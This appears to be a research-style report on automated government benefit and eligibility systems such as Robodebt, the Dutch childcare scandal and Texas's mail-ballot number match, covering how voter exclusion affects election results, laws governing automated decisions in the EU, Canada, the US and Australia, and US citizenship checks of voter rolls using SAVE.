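The Australian record is the most complete. The royal commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal. She also criticised how far public servants had gone to please ministers who wanted savings.

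The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two officials, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had acted corruptly. Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues at the social services department while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and prime minister from 2018 to 2022.

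Neither inquiry reported a plan to weaken the opposition's voters. This is meaningful evidence, though not proof, that none existed, because the Labor government that set up the royal commission to examine its conservative predecessors would have had every reason to publicise such a plan. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Labor's attorney-general, Rowland, accused the former government of "heartless and disastrous policies" but not of rigging elections.

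Politicians could still have gained from the scheme by looking tough, because a party can win votes by portraying taxpayers and welfare recipients as opponents without stopping any claimant from voting. The royal commission urged politicians to abandon that portrayal, according to a government summary released by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry.

In the Netherlands, blame fell on more than one party. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. Parties had demanded stricter checks after news in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were collecting Dutch benefits. Using nationality was a deliberate choice with a discriminatory effect, but it would have been a poor way to remove opposition voters, because people without Dutch nationality cannot vote in national elections. The Labour party, which had long attracted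 many voters of migrant origin, was also in government from 2012 to 2017.

South Africa comes closest to proven deliberate exclusion, if Twala's ruling survives the appeal, but the purpose he identified was to save money. Poor South Africans have long been an important source of votes for the African National Congress (ANC), which introduced the rules, so the party had little electoral reason to exclude them. Robodebt looks more like an error that officials tolerated, since they had a legal warning before it began. MiDAS's errors probably began with bad data and careless design, and the record is less clear about when its managers understood how often it was wrong.

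The governments responsible fared differently, and the scandals explain only part of what happened to them:

- **Michigan:** Governor Rick Snyder, a Republican, won re-election in 2014 while MiDAS was running. He could not stand again in 2018, when a Democrat won.
- **Australia:** the conservative coalition won the elections of 2016 and 2019 during Robodebt and lost in May 2022.
- **Netherlands:** Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. His party came first again two months later, and the same four parties formed his next government.
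- **South Africa:** the ANC lost its majority in 2024, for the first time since 1994, but kept the presidency and formed a coalition.

Robodebt ran through two national elections, and MiDAS through one election for governor, before anyone stopped them. For entrenchment, the dates of these elections matter more than the results, because a government that used such a system against its opponents might benefit at the polls well before a court or inquiry intervened. It would also need a way to identify those opponents. Venezuela's officials had a list of petition signatures, whereas Michigan and Australia were matching wage records, which are a much weaker guide to how someone votes.

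## How much exclusion changes election results

To change most election results, even a government that could identify its opponents would have to keep a great many of them from voting. *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins* (Grimmer and Hersh, 2024) shows how to work out the number, which depends on the share of voters a rule targets, how far their turnout falls, and how strongly they favour one party.

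### The calculation

Suppose an electorate has *N* people. A rule targets a share *t* of them and lowers turnout in that group by *d*, and a share *s* of the group's voters support party A. In simplified form, party A's lead over party B shrinks by

*N* × *t* × *d* × (2*s* − 1).

The last term accounts for the party B supporters whom the rule also stops from voting. If the excluded group splits evenly between the two parties, the term is zero and neither party gains, however many people lose their vote.

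In Grimmer and Hersh's example, a Democrat wins 51 to 49 in a state with one million voters, and a Republican legislature then adds a requirement for voting. The requirement targets 4% of voters, 60% of whom are Democrats, and lowers their turnout by three percentage points. The Democrats lose 720 votes and the Republicans lose 480, a net shift of 240 votes.

A much stricter eligibility system could reverse the same result. Suppose it flags 12% of the million voters, flagging prevents 80% of them from voting, and 75% of them are Democrats.

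| | Mild rule | Strict system |
|---|---|---|
| Voters targeted | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Votes lost | 1,200 | 96,000 |
| Democratic votes lost | 720 | 72,000 |
| Republican votes lost | 480 | 24,000 |
| Net shift | 240 | 48,000 |
| Democratic share afterwards | 50.99% | 48.45% |

The strict system's net shift is 200 times as large. It affects three times as many people, and they favor one party by a margin two and a half times as large. Most of the difference comes from *d*, which is nearly 27 times as large because an eligibility system can refuse nearly everyone it affects, while a rule that makes voting less convenient discourages only a few.

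Even if better remedies got half of the blocked voters back on the list in time, the Republican would still win by 4,000 votes. Poor targeting would help the Democrat more. If only 60% of the flagged group were Democratic, the Democrat would win by 800 votes even if the system blocked all 96,000 people.

### Which rules should cause alarm

One of the two kinds of rule that would worry Grimmer and Hersh targets a large group of people who vote alike and sharply lowers their turnout. Their example is Louisiana before and after its 1898 constitution. In the median parish in 1896, 54% of eligible citizens were Black, and 88% of Black men and 85% of white men were registered. If everyone registered had voted, and voted along racial lines, the candidate Black voters preferred would have won with 55% of the vote. By 1900, registration had fallen to 1% of Black men and 57% of white men, and the other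 candidate would have won with more than 98%.

The rules for recounts are also a concern. Officials in a recount already know that the race is nearly tied, and rejecting a disputed ballot removes that vote completely. A few biased decisions can then change the winner, which is why Florida's 2000 election still matters so much.

### Why modern voting rules have had small effects

Few recent American rules come close to meeting those conditions. Arizona used to reject the whole ballot of anyone who voted in the wrong precinct. In the figures Grimmer and Hersh examine, there were only 3,800 such ballots, and they estimate that rejecting them gave Republicans a net gain of about 177 votes. Donald Trump won the state in 2016 by more than 90,000 votes.

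Laws that bar people with felony convictions from voting affect far more people, about 4.6 million, or 2% of eligible voters. In Mississippi the share is 11%. The ban stops all of them from voting, but probably only about a tenth would vote if they could, so *d* is closer to 10 points than to 100.

People barred from voting because of felony convictions are politically mixed. In Florida, 94% of Black former felons who registered with a party chose the Democrats, compared with 36% of non-Black former felons who did so, but Black people make up only about a third of those barred nationally. Grimmer and Hersh estimate that ending the bans would help Democrats in 29 states and Republicans in 19. The largest shift would be in Virginia, where ending the ban would have lowered Trump's share of the 2020 vote by 0.07 percentage points. Party preferences in this group are hard to measure, so the counts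 of states are less certain than the finding that the effects are small.

Researchers have studied voter identification laws most closely. Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons compared states from 2008 to 2018 and found that these laws had no effect on overall turnout. But Grimmer and Yoder (2021), in *The durable differential deterrent effects of strict photo identification laws*, found that North Carolina's law reduced turnout among the 3% of voters who had no suitable identification. Their turnout in the 2016 primary fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to other voters. That is about 21 votes in an electorate of 100,000, and the effect on the margin between two parties would be smaller if both lost votes.

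A study by Hajnal, Lajevardi and Nielson reported that voter identification laws sharply reduced minority turnout. Grimmer and other researchers reran its models and found that the laws appeared to affect turnout even before states had passed them, which suggested that something else explained the differences in turnout. The original researchers disputed the criticism, but their response was unconvincing, according to The Monkey Cage's *A new controversy erupts over whether voter identification laws suppress minority turnout* (2018).

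A rule can have a small effect on elections and still discriminate. In a brief for a North Carolina court case, Grimmer (2022) said that identification laws of this sort measurably lower turnout and fall more heavily on minority voters. In 2016, Texas let people vote without identification if they filed a form declaring a reason. Fraga and Miller (2021) studied 16,000 of these forms in *Who Does Voter ID Keep from Voting?* A strict law would have turned these voters away, and they were disproportionately Black and Latino.

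A rule that lowers the Black share of the electorate can also lower the Republican share of the vote. Grimmer and Hersh use 2020 survey data to estimate the effect of a hypothetical rule that cuts turnout by ten points among people with below-median incomes and no university degree. The Black share of the electorate falls from 10.9% to 10.3%. The Republican share of the vote also falls, from 46.8% to 46.5%, because most people in the group are white and the group as a whole leans Republican. A politician who used poverty or race as a proxy for party could therefore hurt his own side.

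### Texas's number match for postal votes

In 2021 Texas passed a law, Senate Bill 1, that worked much more like an eligibility system. Postal voting there is mainly for people who are over 65, disabled or away from home. The law made them write an identification number on both their application and their ballot envelope. Officials had to reject either one if the number was missing or did not match the voter's registration record. A woman who had registered decades earlier with her driving licence could be rejected for giving part of her social security number, even though both numbers were hers.

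*Restrictive Mail Voting Rules Burden Minority Voters* (Miller, Morris and colleagues, 2024) tracked some 215,000 people who requested postal ballots for the March 2022 primary in Texas. About one in seven had an application or ballot rejected, and roughly 90% of them did not vote in the primary another way. Some would not have voted anyway, since about a fifth of people whose applications succeeded never returned a ballot. But most of those rejected later in the process had already filled in a ballot. Of more than 18,000 such people, only 344 voted in person, according to Votebeat's *New study shows lasting effects of Texas’ ID requirements* (2025). The statewide rejection rate was 12%, up from 1% at the 2020 presidential election.

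Non-white voters were 56% more likely than white voters to have a ballot rejected, after adjusting for age, county and other differences. Miller and colleagues found no clear difference between the parties in ballot rejections under the new rule, and Democrats' applications were rejected less often than Republicans', although the law's opponents had expected it to hurt Democrats too. Of voters who had an application or ballot rejected, 48.5% had tried to vote in the Democratic primary, compared with 54.1% of those who had no rejection. In the formula, *d* was very large but (2*s* − 1) was close to zero.

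The rejections also reduced turnout in the general election that November. Miller and colleagues compared the rejected voters with the others, using both groups' turnout in earlier midterm elections to estimate how many would normally have voted. A rejected application lowered turnout by 17 percentage points, partly because a successful application in the spring usually brought a ballot for November as well. People whose ballots were rejected in March should still have received a November ballot, and their turnout fell by only 1.5 points. Very few people in either group were rejected a second time, so counting November's rejections would have missed nearly all of this loss.

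Turnout figures also don't measure the effort of people who managed to vote. An election official told Votebeat that some Texans sent in two or three corrected applications before their county accepted one. Others had asked for a postal ballot because of age or illness but had to get to a polling place instead.

Counties could reduce the burden with simple instructions. Collin County rejected more than 700 of about 7,000 postal ballots in the primary because of the new requirement. It then began enclosing instructions that showed voters where to write the number, and it rejected 85 ballots in November.

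### Close races and combined rules

The main objection to treating small effects as harmless is that they can decide very close elections. The political scientist Jacob Grumbach told Roth (2023), in *Changes in state election laws have little impact on results*, that some of these laws could plausibly have swung the 2016 presidential election under Grimmer and Hersh's own framework. In 2020 the winner took three pivotal states by 0.7 percentage points or less.

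Very close elections are uncommon. Grimmer and Hersh note that only about a tenth of contested races with margins of up to ten points are decided by less than one point. A rule that cut one party's lead by a point would change the result only where that party would otherwise have won by less than a point, perhaps one in 20 of these races. The mild rule in their example cuts the lead by 0.024 points and would change the result in roughly one in 800.

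Small chances of changing individual races add up, though. If a rule has a 5% chance of changing each of ten independent races, the chance that it changes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A party contesting hundreds of seats might occasionally gain one this way, without knowing in advance which one.

Several rules together might have a larger effect than one. Eitan Hersh accepted this in an interview with Roth but argued that nobody could predict which party would benefit. He and Grimmer tested this with a hypothetical package of six reforms in Mississippi, including election-day registration and postal voting for all. They calculated that turnout would rise by about four percentage points, while the partisan effect could range from 26,000 extra votes for the Democrats to nearly 27,000 for the Republicans. Most of that range comes from conflicting estimates of which party postal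 voting helps.

Grimmer and Hersh's evidence from real packages of rules is less decisive. Many Southern states tightened their voting rules after the 2013 *Shelby County* ruling freed them from needing federal approval. They estimate that turnout in those states was 0.6 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, with a margin of error from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 3.9. That range rules out a collapse like that of the 1890s, but not a moderate decline.

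The Democratic lawyer Marc Elias told Roth that Republicans target voting rules because they know the rules matter. That is good evidence of what politicians believe but weak evidence that they are right. In a later essay, *Evidence vs. Hyperbole*, Grimmer and Hersh (2024) argue that the effects are too small for lawmakers to forecast. Their argument is strongest for rules that apply to broad groups. Officials with a list of individual opponents, like those in Venezuela's agencies, would not need to guess how a group votes.

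Some scholars judge these rules by their effect on voting rights rather than on election results. Fraga, Ramírez and Fraga (2023), in *American Democracy and Voter Suppression*, treat suppression as an important weakness of American democracy because it targets the voting rights of a disfavoured group. Grimmer and Hersh agree that the public should care about discriminatory intent and minority participation whichever party wins.

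### What losing a benefit does to voting

Losing a benefit affects an election only if it changes turnout or party support. Tennessee provided a large test in 2005, when new eligibility rules removed about 170,000 adults from TennCare, its Medicaid programme, in three months. The share of adults on Medicaid fell by more than five percentage points, and the uninsured share rose by almost as much relative to other Southern states, according to *The Effect of Disenrollment from Medicaid on Employment*.

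*Disenrolled* (Haselswerdt and Michener, 2019) used the cuts to study how losing public health insurance affects voting. Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy news organisation, reports that the study linked the losses to lower turnout. Even a substantial drop among the people removed would have had a limited partisan effect. If their turnout had fallen by a hypothetical five percentage points, Tennessee would have lost 8,500 votes. If those votes would have split 60 to 40 between the parties, the net shift would have been 1,700 votes.

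Oregon's 2008 Medicaid lottery provided a cleaner test of how gaining a benefit affects turnout. The state chose at random which low-income adults could apply, so winners and losers differed only by chance. The economists Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that Medicaid raised turnout by about 7% in that November's presidential election but found no increase in later elections up to the 2010 midterms.

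When many states expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, higher enrolment again went with higher turnout. Jake Haselswerdt compared the 2012 and 2014 elections and thought that new beneficiaries and opponents of the law were probably both responsible, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *States with expanded Medicaid program saw higher voter turnout*. This correlation is weaker evidence than the Oregon lottery, but it suggests that a benefit can bring out voters on both sides.

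How well the state runs a programme may affect elections as much as who qualifies for it. The political scientist Jamila Michener finds that Medicaid mobilises voters only if it is effective and well administered, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Medicaid and Obamacare Drive Voting* (2019). Vladimir Kogan, also a political scientist, found that the Affordable Care Act generally helped Democrats, but that a late rise in advertised insurance prices moved votes to Trump in 2016. A government that makes its opponents' benefits harder to claim could therefore lose votes too.

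### Whether a small advantage grows

For an advantage to compound, its effect at one election must make the next effect larger. That could happen if excluded voters stay away. Suppose a system newly excludes 1% of the electorate before each election, and a share *r* of those already excluded remain out at the next one. Over many elections, the total excluded approaches

1% / (1 − *r*).

If automated decisions newly exclude 1% of the electorate at each election, the total excluded depends on how many people stay excluded from one election to the next. If a fifth do, the total levels off at 1.25% of the electorate. If 90% do, it approaches 10%. Excluding 10% of the electorate would turn a 51 to 49 Democratic win into an exact tie if the excluded group were 60% Democratic and 40% Republican. The total would take about seven elections to reach 5%, which gives opponents and courts time to react.

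The Texas results imply a low value of *r*. About 85% of the rejected voters had voted in recent general elections, so a 17-point fall in turnout means roughly a fifth of the likely voters whose applications failed did not vote in November. For those with rejected ballots, the share was about 2%. But the rejected voters were unusually committed, and occasional voters may be less likely to vote again after a rejection.

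Striking down the rule may not bring every excluded voter back. In North Carolina, Grimmer and Yoder found that people without identification were still less likely to vote after the state stopped enforcing its voter ID law. An eligibility system that removes people until they register again could have a much higher *r* than a rule that rejects a single ballot, because anyone who does nothing remains excluded.

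A party that wins office could also increase its advantage by tightening the rules further. Naidu found that each new poll tax or literacy test after 1890 raised Southern Democrats' share of the vote, but they already held the legislatures. A party with a tiny advantage must first win an election it would otherwise have lost, and its opponents may undo the rule when they next take power. American voting has become easier on the whole over the past fifty years, as Grimmer and Hersh point out, and nearly half the states now let people register on election day.

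Opponents can also respond by getting more of their own supporters to vote, and some researchers think this counter-mobilisation hides the true effect of restrictive laws. Cantoni and Pons found that after states adopted strict identification laws, campaign contact with non-white voters rose by 4.1 percentage points relative to white voters. Grimmer and Hersh applied that figure to Hispanic voters in Arizona in 2020, assuming that every extra contact was a personal visit and that 4% of visits produced a vote. They calculated a net Democratic gain of about 620 votes in an electorate of 3.3 million.

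Grimmer and Hersh conclude that a response of this size is far too small to hide a large effect. It could still offset a small one. The Arizona figure, about 190 votes per million, would replace most of the 240 lost under their mild rule, but less than half of one per cent of the 48,000 lost under the strict system.

A harsh exclusion might provoke much more anger and campaigning than an identification law, but the evidence on anger is thin. In one experiment, reading articles about identification laws made people more willing to take part in politics generally. When one of the experimenters reran the analysis for Grimmer and Hersh using only the intention to vote, the effect disappeared. Grimmer and Hersh also found no sign that identification laws affected turnout differently in swing states, where campaigns work hardest, than elsewhere.

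Campaigns also need to know whom to help early enough to act. If a state sends notices months before an election, volunteers can help people find documents and appeal. A voter who first learns at the polling place that she is off the list may have no remedy that day unless her state allows election-day registration or a provisional ballot.

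## 2018 to 2026: legal duties on governments that automate decisions

A voter or claimant can contest an automated decision in time only if she knows about it. Since 2018, several governments have required agencies to tell people about automated decisions, and some also require agencies to assess a system before using it.

| | Whom the agency must tell | Who assesses the system before use | Who may inspect it | What a wronged person can obtain |
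|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The person affected | The agency | An independent authority and the courts | Correction, compensation and often human review |
| EU AI Act | The person affected | The supplier and the agency | National authorities | An explanation, and a complaint to the authority |
| Canada's directive | The person affected and the public | The agency, with expert review of riskier systems | The agency and outsiders it authorises | An explanation and existing appeals |
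| Dutch and British registers | The public | Nobody, under the register itself | Anyone can read the entry, but not the system | Nothing directly |
| US federal memo | The public, through a yearly inventory | The agency | The agency and the White House budget office | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" |
| Australian law | The public, through agency websites | No general duty | Watchdogs such as the Ombudsman | Existing appeals |

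### The European limit on decisions made only by software

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Losing a benefit or a licence would normally qualify. The right applies to decisions made by simple rule-based software as well as by AI.

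An agency can still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract requires it, or if a national or EU law authorises it. Someone who consented or signed a contract can demand that a human review the decision. Government agencies mostly rely on a law, and the legislature then chooses the safeguards, which must be "suitable".

It was long unclear whether an agency could avoid the limit on automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender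 "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, since the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

By the same reasoning, a welfare office's risk score could count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it. The Court set no percentage, so the outcome of a dispute will depend on how officials use the score. It is less clear whether the limit covers a score that only selects people for a check, as the Dutch childcare model did. In a second credit case, in 2025, the Court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure actually used on them. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much to disclose.

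Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but a 2025 law relaxed its limits on automated decisions. British agencies may now leave most decisions to software if people can contest them and ask for a human to step in. The stricter limit remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, cut or reclaim them. The supplier must check its data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before first use, the public body must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, describing whom it will affect, what harm it could do them, which staff will oversee it and how people can complain. The body must then notify a national supervisor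 of the results. It must also tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case, and they can ask what part the system played.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for benefit systems to 2 December 2027. Authorities with a system already running by then must comply by 2 August 2030, unless they significantly change its design sooner. An unchanged benefits system could therefore operate without meeting the duties for four years after the original date.

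The same amendments let an agency copy parts of its data protection assessment into its rights assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but an agency that missed a problem in the first assessment could repeat the omission in the second. Agencies may also process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to check whether a system is biased, though the amendments expressly provide that this permission does not oblige them to check.

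Some eligibility systems fall outside the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The European Union cites tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example of biased systems that are not classed as high-risk, so a city that scored applicants for taxi licences might need no rights assessment. The high-risk list does not name voter-list software either. It covers AI intended to influence an election's outcome or how people vote, but a government is unlikely to describe its voter-list maintenance that way. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have applied to Robodebt, which relied on simple arithmetic.

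### Assessments in Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound most federal departments since 2019. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including simple rules. The department answers a questionnaire about the system's risks and the precautions it has taken, and the score puts the system in one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

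Good precautions reduce a system's score by 15%, which can move it to a level where software may decide alone. For example, a system that scores 55% of the maximum belongs in the third level, which starts just above 50%, but the reduction brings it down to about 47%, in the second level. The department answers the questions itself but must publish the results. Experts must review all but the lowest-risk systems, though they may work for another part of the government. The department must notify people before the decision and explain it if it goes against them. The directive doesn't apply to Canada's chief electoral officer, who answers to parliament. This exemption protects the office from ministers, but it also leaves the federal voter register without the directive's safeguards.

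In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget director, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights or access to government services, even when an official signs off on them. An agency that uses such a system must test it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who use it. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, but that person works for the same agency.

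People must also have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". But the required practices don't include telling people that AI played a part in their case, and people who don't know this can hardly ask for a review of it.

The US memo does not apply to national security systems or to software that follows only human-written rules. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can waive any required practice if following it would increase risks or seriously impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to the budget office and normally publish a summary. The memo also excludes the Federal Election Commission, which matters little here because the commission regulates campaign money, not voter lists. A much larger gap is that the memo binds only federal agencies, while states run the voter lists and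 decide who gets Medicaid.

### Registers and what they leave out

The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022. Britain began publishing similar records voluntarily and made them compulsory for central departments in 2024. An entry typically explains what a tool does, which data it uses and what part staff play. Both countries allow exceptions for matters such as security.

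Both registers were far from complete at first, though they have grown since. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI in 2024, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5% of those were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. In Britain, a parliamentary committee counted 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after publication became compulsory. The Dutch audit is more informative because it started from a list of systems in use, whereas the British count has no total to compare with.

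Australia has no central register, but its freedom of information law requires agencies to publish how they make decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a report by the country's information regulator, examined the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on it. Outside evidence suggested that two more were automating decisions without disclosing it. The regulator could not tell whether the remaining 17 automated decisions. Some of these may not have used their authority, so the 19 agencies that disclosed nothing did not necessarily break the law, but the public could learn little from their websites about whether they automated decisions.

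Under the Australian law, a person must not suffer from an unpublished rule if she could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing about it. This unusual protection could help a claimant who lost money because an agency did not publish its method of calculating income, though she would first have to discover that the rule existed.

### Australia's unfinished reform

After the royal commission on Robodebt reported in 2023, the Australian government said it would consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it announced that the attorney-general would lead work on a framework. That September Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill to create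 one. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still developing its own safeguards, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

Some smaller duties have come sooner. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include information about automated decisions, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The information regulator has also added its disclosure recommendations to its guidelines, OAIC's *ICON alert edition 30* reports.

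Automation has moved faster than the general reform. In November 2025 Australia began requiring the use of a tool that sorts older people into funding levels for care. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, even for some people whose health had worsened, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. People requested 834 internal reviews. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors use their judgement again, but the lower house had not passed it by July 2026.

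Australia's parliament passed a new law on disability support in August 2026 (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). The bill, as introduced, let computers make decisions that call for discretion or judgement. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, called it "baffling" that the bill allowed this with so few safeguards. Santow, a former human rights commissioner, also warned that automated decisions would be harder to review.

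*Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) describes some protections that the government then added. The agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Seven days is little time to find a lawyer and persuade a court to intervene. An independent review will follow in 2029.

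A more substantial protection requires the agency to try to reach a person at least five times, by the means they prefer, before suspending their support for not responding. The first and last attempts must be three to four months apart, and attempts made while the person is homeless or in hospital do not count. Wisconsin, by comparison, removed voters who did not answer one postcard within 30 days.

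Australia also planned to resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties in late October 2026. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that Australia had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of faulty software and failures to follow social security policy. The department responsible said it was making the necessary software changes and improving training. Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

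### How often an assessment stops a system

No government in this comparison regularly publishes the share of its assessments that stop or change a system. The best recent evidence comes from the United States, where agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices or stop using any AI that lacked them. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

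The Department of Veterans Affairs kept 90 high-impact systems in use and retired four or returned them to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements, but gave no number. The Energy Department reclassified two general Microsoft assistants as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes show that an agency can escape the duties by reclassifying a system, though they may well have been right, since an office assistant rarely decides anyone's benefits.

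Agencies invoked few waivers. One, for a document search tool at a nuclear weapons laboratory, removed the independent review. The departments of homeland security, justice, and health and human services were among those that had neither published an update nor replied to FedScoop. Outsiders therefore could not check whether some of the departments with the most power over people's lives had followed the safeguards, although a missing update does not prove that a department skipped them.

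### The cost of the duties

Supporters of faster adoption argue that such duties delay useful services. Vought told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", and the European Union justified its postponement partly by saying that the compliance burden was heavier than expected. Australia's Department of Education warned that new publication rules must not create unnecessary administrative work for agencies. The concern is reasonable, because a disabled person waiting for a payment also suffers if an agency spends months documenting software that would have approved her claim in a day.

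The Australian regulator replies that publishing information saves work because fewer people then need to request it individually. In Europe, part of the problem was that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, which is a reason to prepare them sooner rather than drop the duties. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that US agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under President Biden.

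Neither side gives figures for how many services the duties delayed or how many errors they prevented. A sensible compromise would be to require less of software that only approves people and keep the full assessment for systems that can refuse or suspend benefits or demand money back. Canada's impact levels and the American high-impact test already partly match the requirements to the risk.

### When the government is the source of the bias

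Canadian and American rules rely heavily on a government acting in good faith. In both countries, the agency describes its own system and judges the risk. A committee of ministers called the Treasury Board oversees compliance in Canada, and a budget office inside the White House does so in the United States, so a biased instruction could come from the overseers themselves. Vought also states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a wronged American would have to rely on other law, as the challengers to the loan-forgiveness rule did. A Canadian can ask a court to review the decision itself, and the published assessment may help her lawyer. Honest procedures also carry some risk, because a later government could, as Peterson argues, learn from a stable review process what will pass.

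The registers also depend on governments being honest. A government that had chosen a proxy for party support could leave it out of the entry or describe its purpose as harmless. But a false entry would at least give journalists and courts a dated official statement to compare with the code or with a whistleblower's documents.

After officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, the Australian government introduced a bill that would make it an offence to withhold reasonable assistance. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* reports that the bill makes an exception where access to IT systems would pose an "unacceptable risk" to the security of electronic records. An agency with something to hide might try to use that exception. The royal commission on Robodebt had strong powers to demand evidence, but it began work only after voters replaced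 the government responsible. Australians could not count on such an inquiry if a government used automated decisions to stay in office.

European law relies least on the government's good faith, because some of the institutions that enforce it are independent of that government. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system the authorities used in poor neighbourhoods to flag people for possible welfare fraud by combining government records. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, saying that fraudsters could exploit it. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. The challengers won without proving that officials meant to discriminate, which would have been very hard to show from a secret model.

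The AI Act will depend more on national authorities. The EU's AI Office will supervise some suppliers, but an agency that only uses their systems will remain under national supervision. The Act lets equality bodies and similar watchdogs obtain a system's documents only through the national supervisor, but they keep any existing power to ask the agency directly. Each country may also decide whether its public bodies can be fined. Both the AI Act and the GDPR exempt national security, which a government might invoke to shield a system from scrutiny.

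An independent authority is also vulnerable to the government it oversees. Hungary replaced its data protection office at the start of 2012 and ended the commissioner's term almost three years early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that ending the term early broke the guarantee of independence, but by then the new authority and its head had been in place for more than two years.

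## 2025 to 2026: a US benefits database used to check voters' citizenship

Legal duties on automated decisions are easiest to enforce when one agency runs the system and is responsible for its results. US checks on voters' citizenship split that responsibility. The federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) searches government records and reports what it finds, and a state or county then decides whether the person stays on the voter list.

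Congress created the search tool, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for certain public benefits. According to the federal appeals court ruling *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), officials generally looked up one person at a time for nearly forty years, using a number that DHS had issued to that person. States began using SAVE to check voters in 2005, but election offices often lacked the DHS numbers, and the system ordinarily had no records of people born in the United States.

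### What changed in 2025

President Trump has long claimed falsely that millions of noncitizens are on the voter rolls. In March 2025 he ordered DHS to give election officials access to citizenship data. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS branch that runs SAVE, had 30 days to comply. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that a senior USCIS official later said on a recorded call that his team had tested the new version of SAVE and released it to users within two weeks.

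States no longer had to pay to use the new version, which let officials search by full or partial Social Security number and upload a whole voter list at once. It also used Social Security Administration records, which cover many US-born citizens.

An election office now uploads a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and identifying numbers. Social Security compares each entry with its own records and reports whether the details match and whether the records list the person as a citizen or as dead. If this check does not confirm that the person is a living citizen, and a DHS number is available, the software searches 16 more federal systems. A USCIS analyst reviews any unresolved cases. If the analyst cannot confirm citizenship, the election office receives an instruction to ask the voter for proof or to supply more information.

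In *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, Sauer, the government's chief advocate in the Supreme Court, stresses that SAVE never reports that anyone is not a citizen, only that it could not confirm citizenship. Local officials have not always kept to that distinction. In February 2026, the Maricopa County Recorder's Office, the election office for the Phoenix area, announced in a press release, *Recorder's Office Identifies 60 Non-Citizens Who Previously Voted in Maricopa County* (2026), that it had found 137 registered voters "who are not U.S. citizens".

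### Why naturalised citizens are misread

Many immigrants get a Social Security number when they start work, years before they become citizens. The Social Security Administration does not require them to report their new citizenship, because it may not affect their benefits. An old entry can therefore list a citizen as a noncitizen indefinitely. One Virginia voter in the appeals court case tried and failed to correct their entry before the November 2025 elections.

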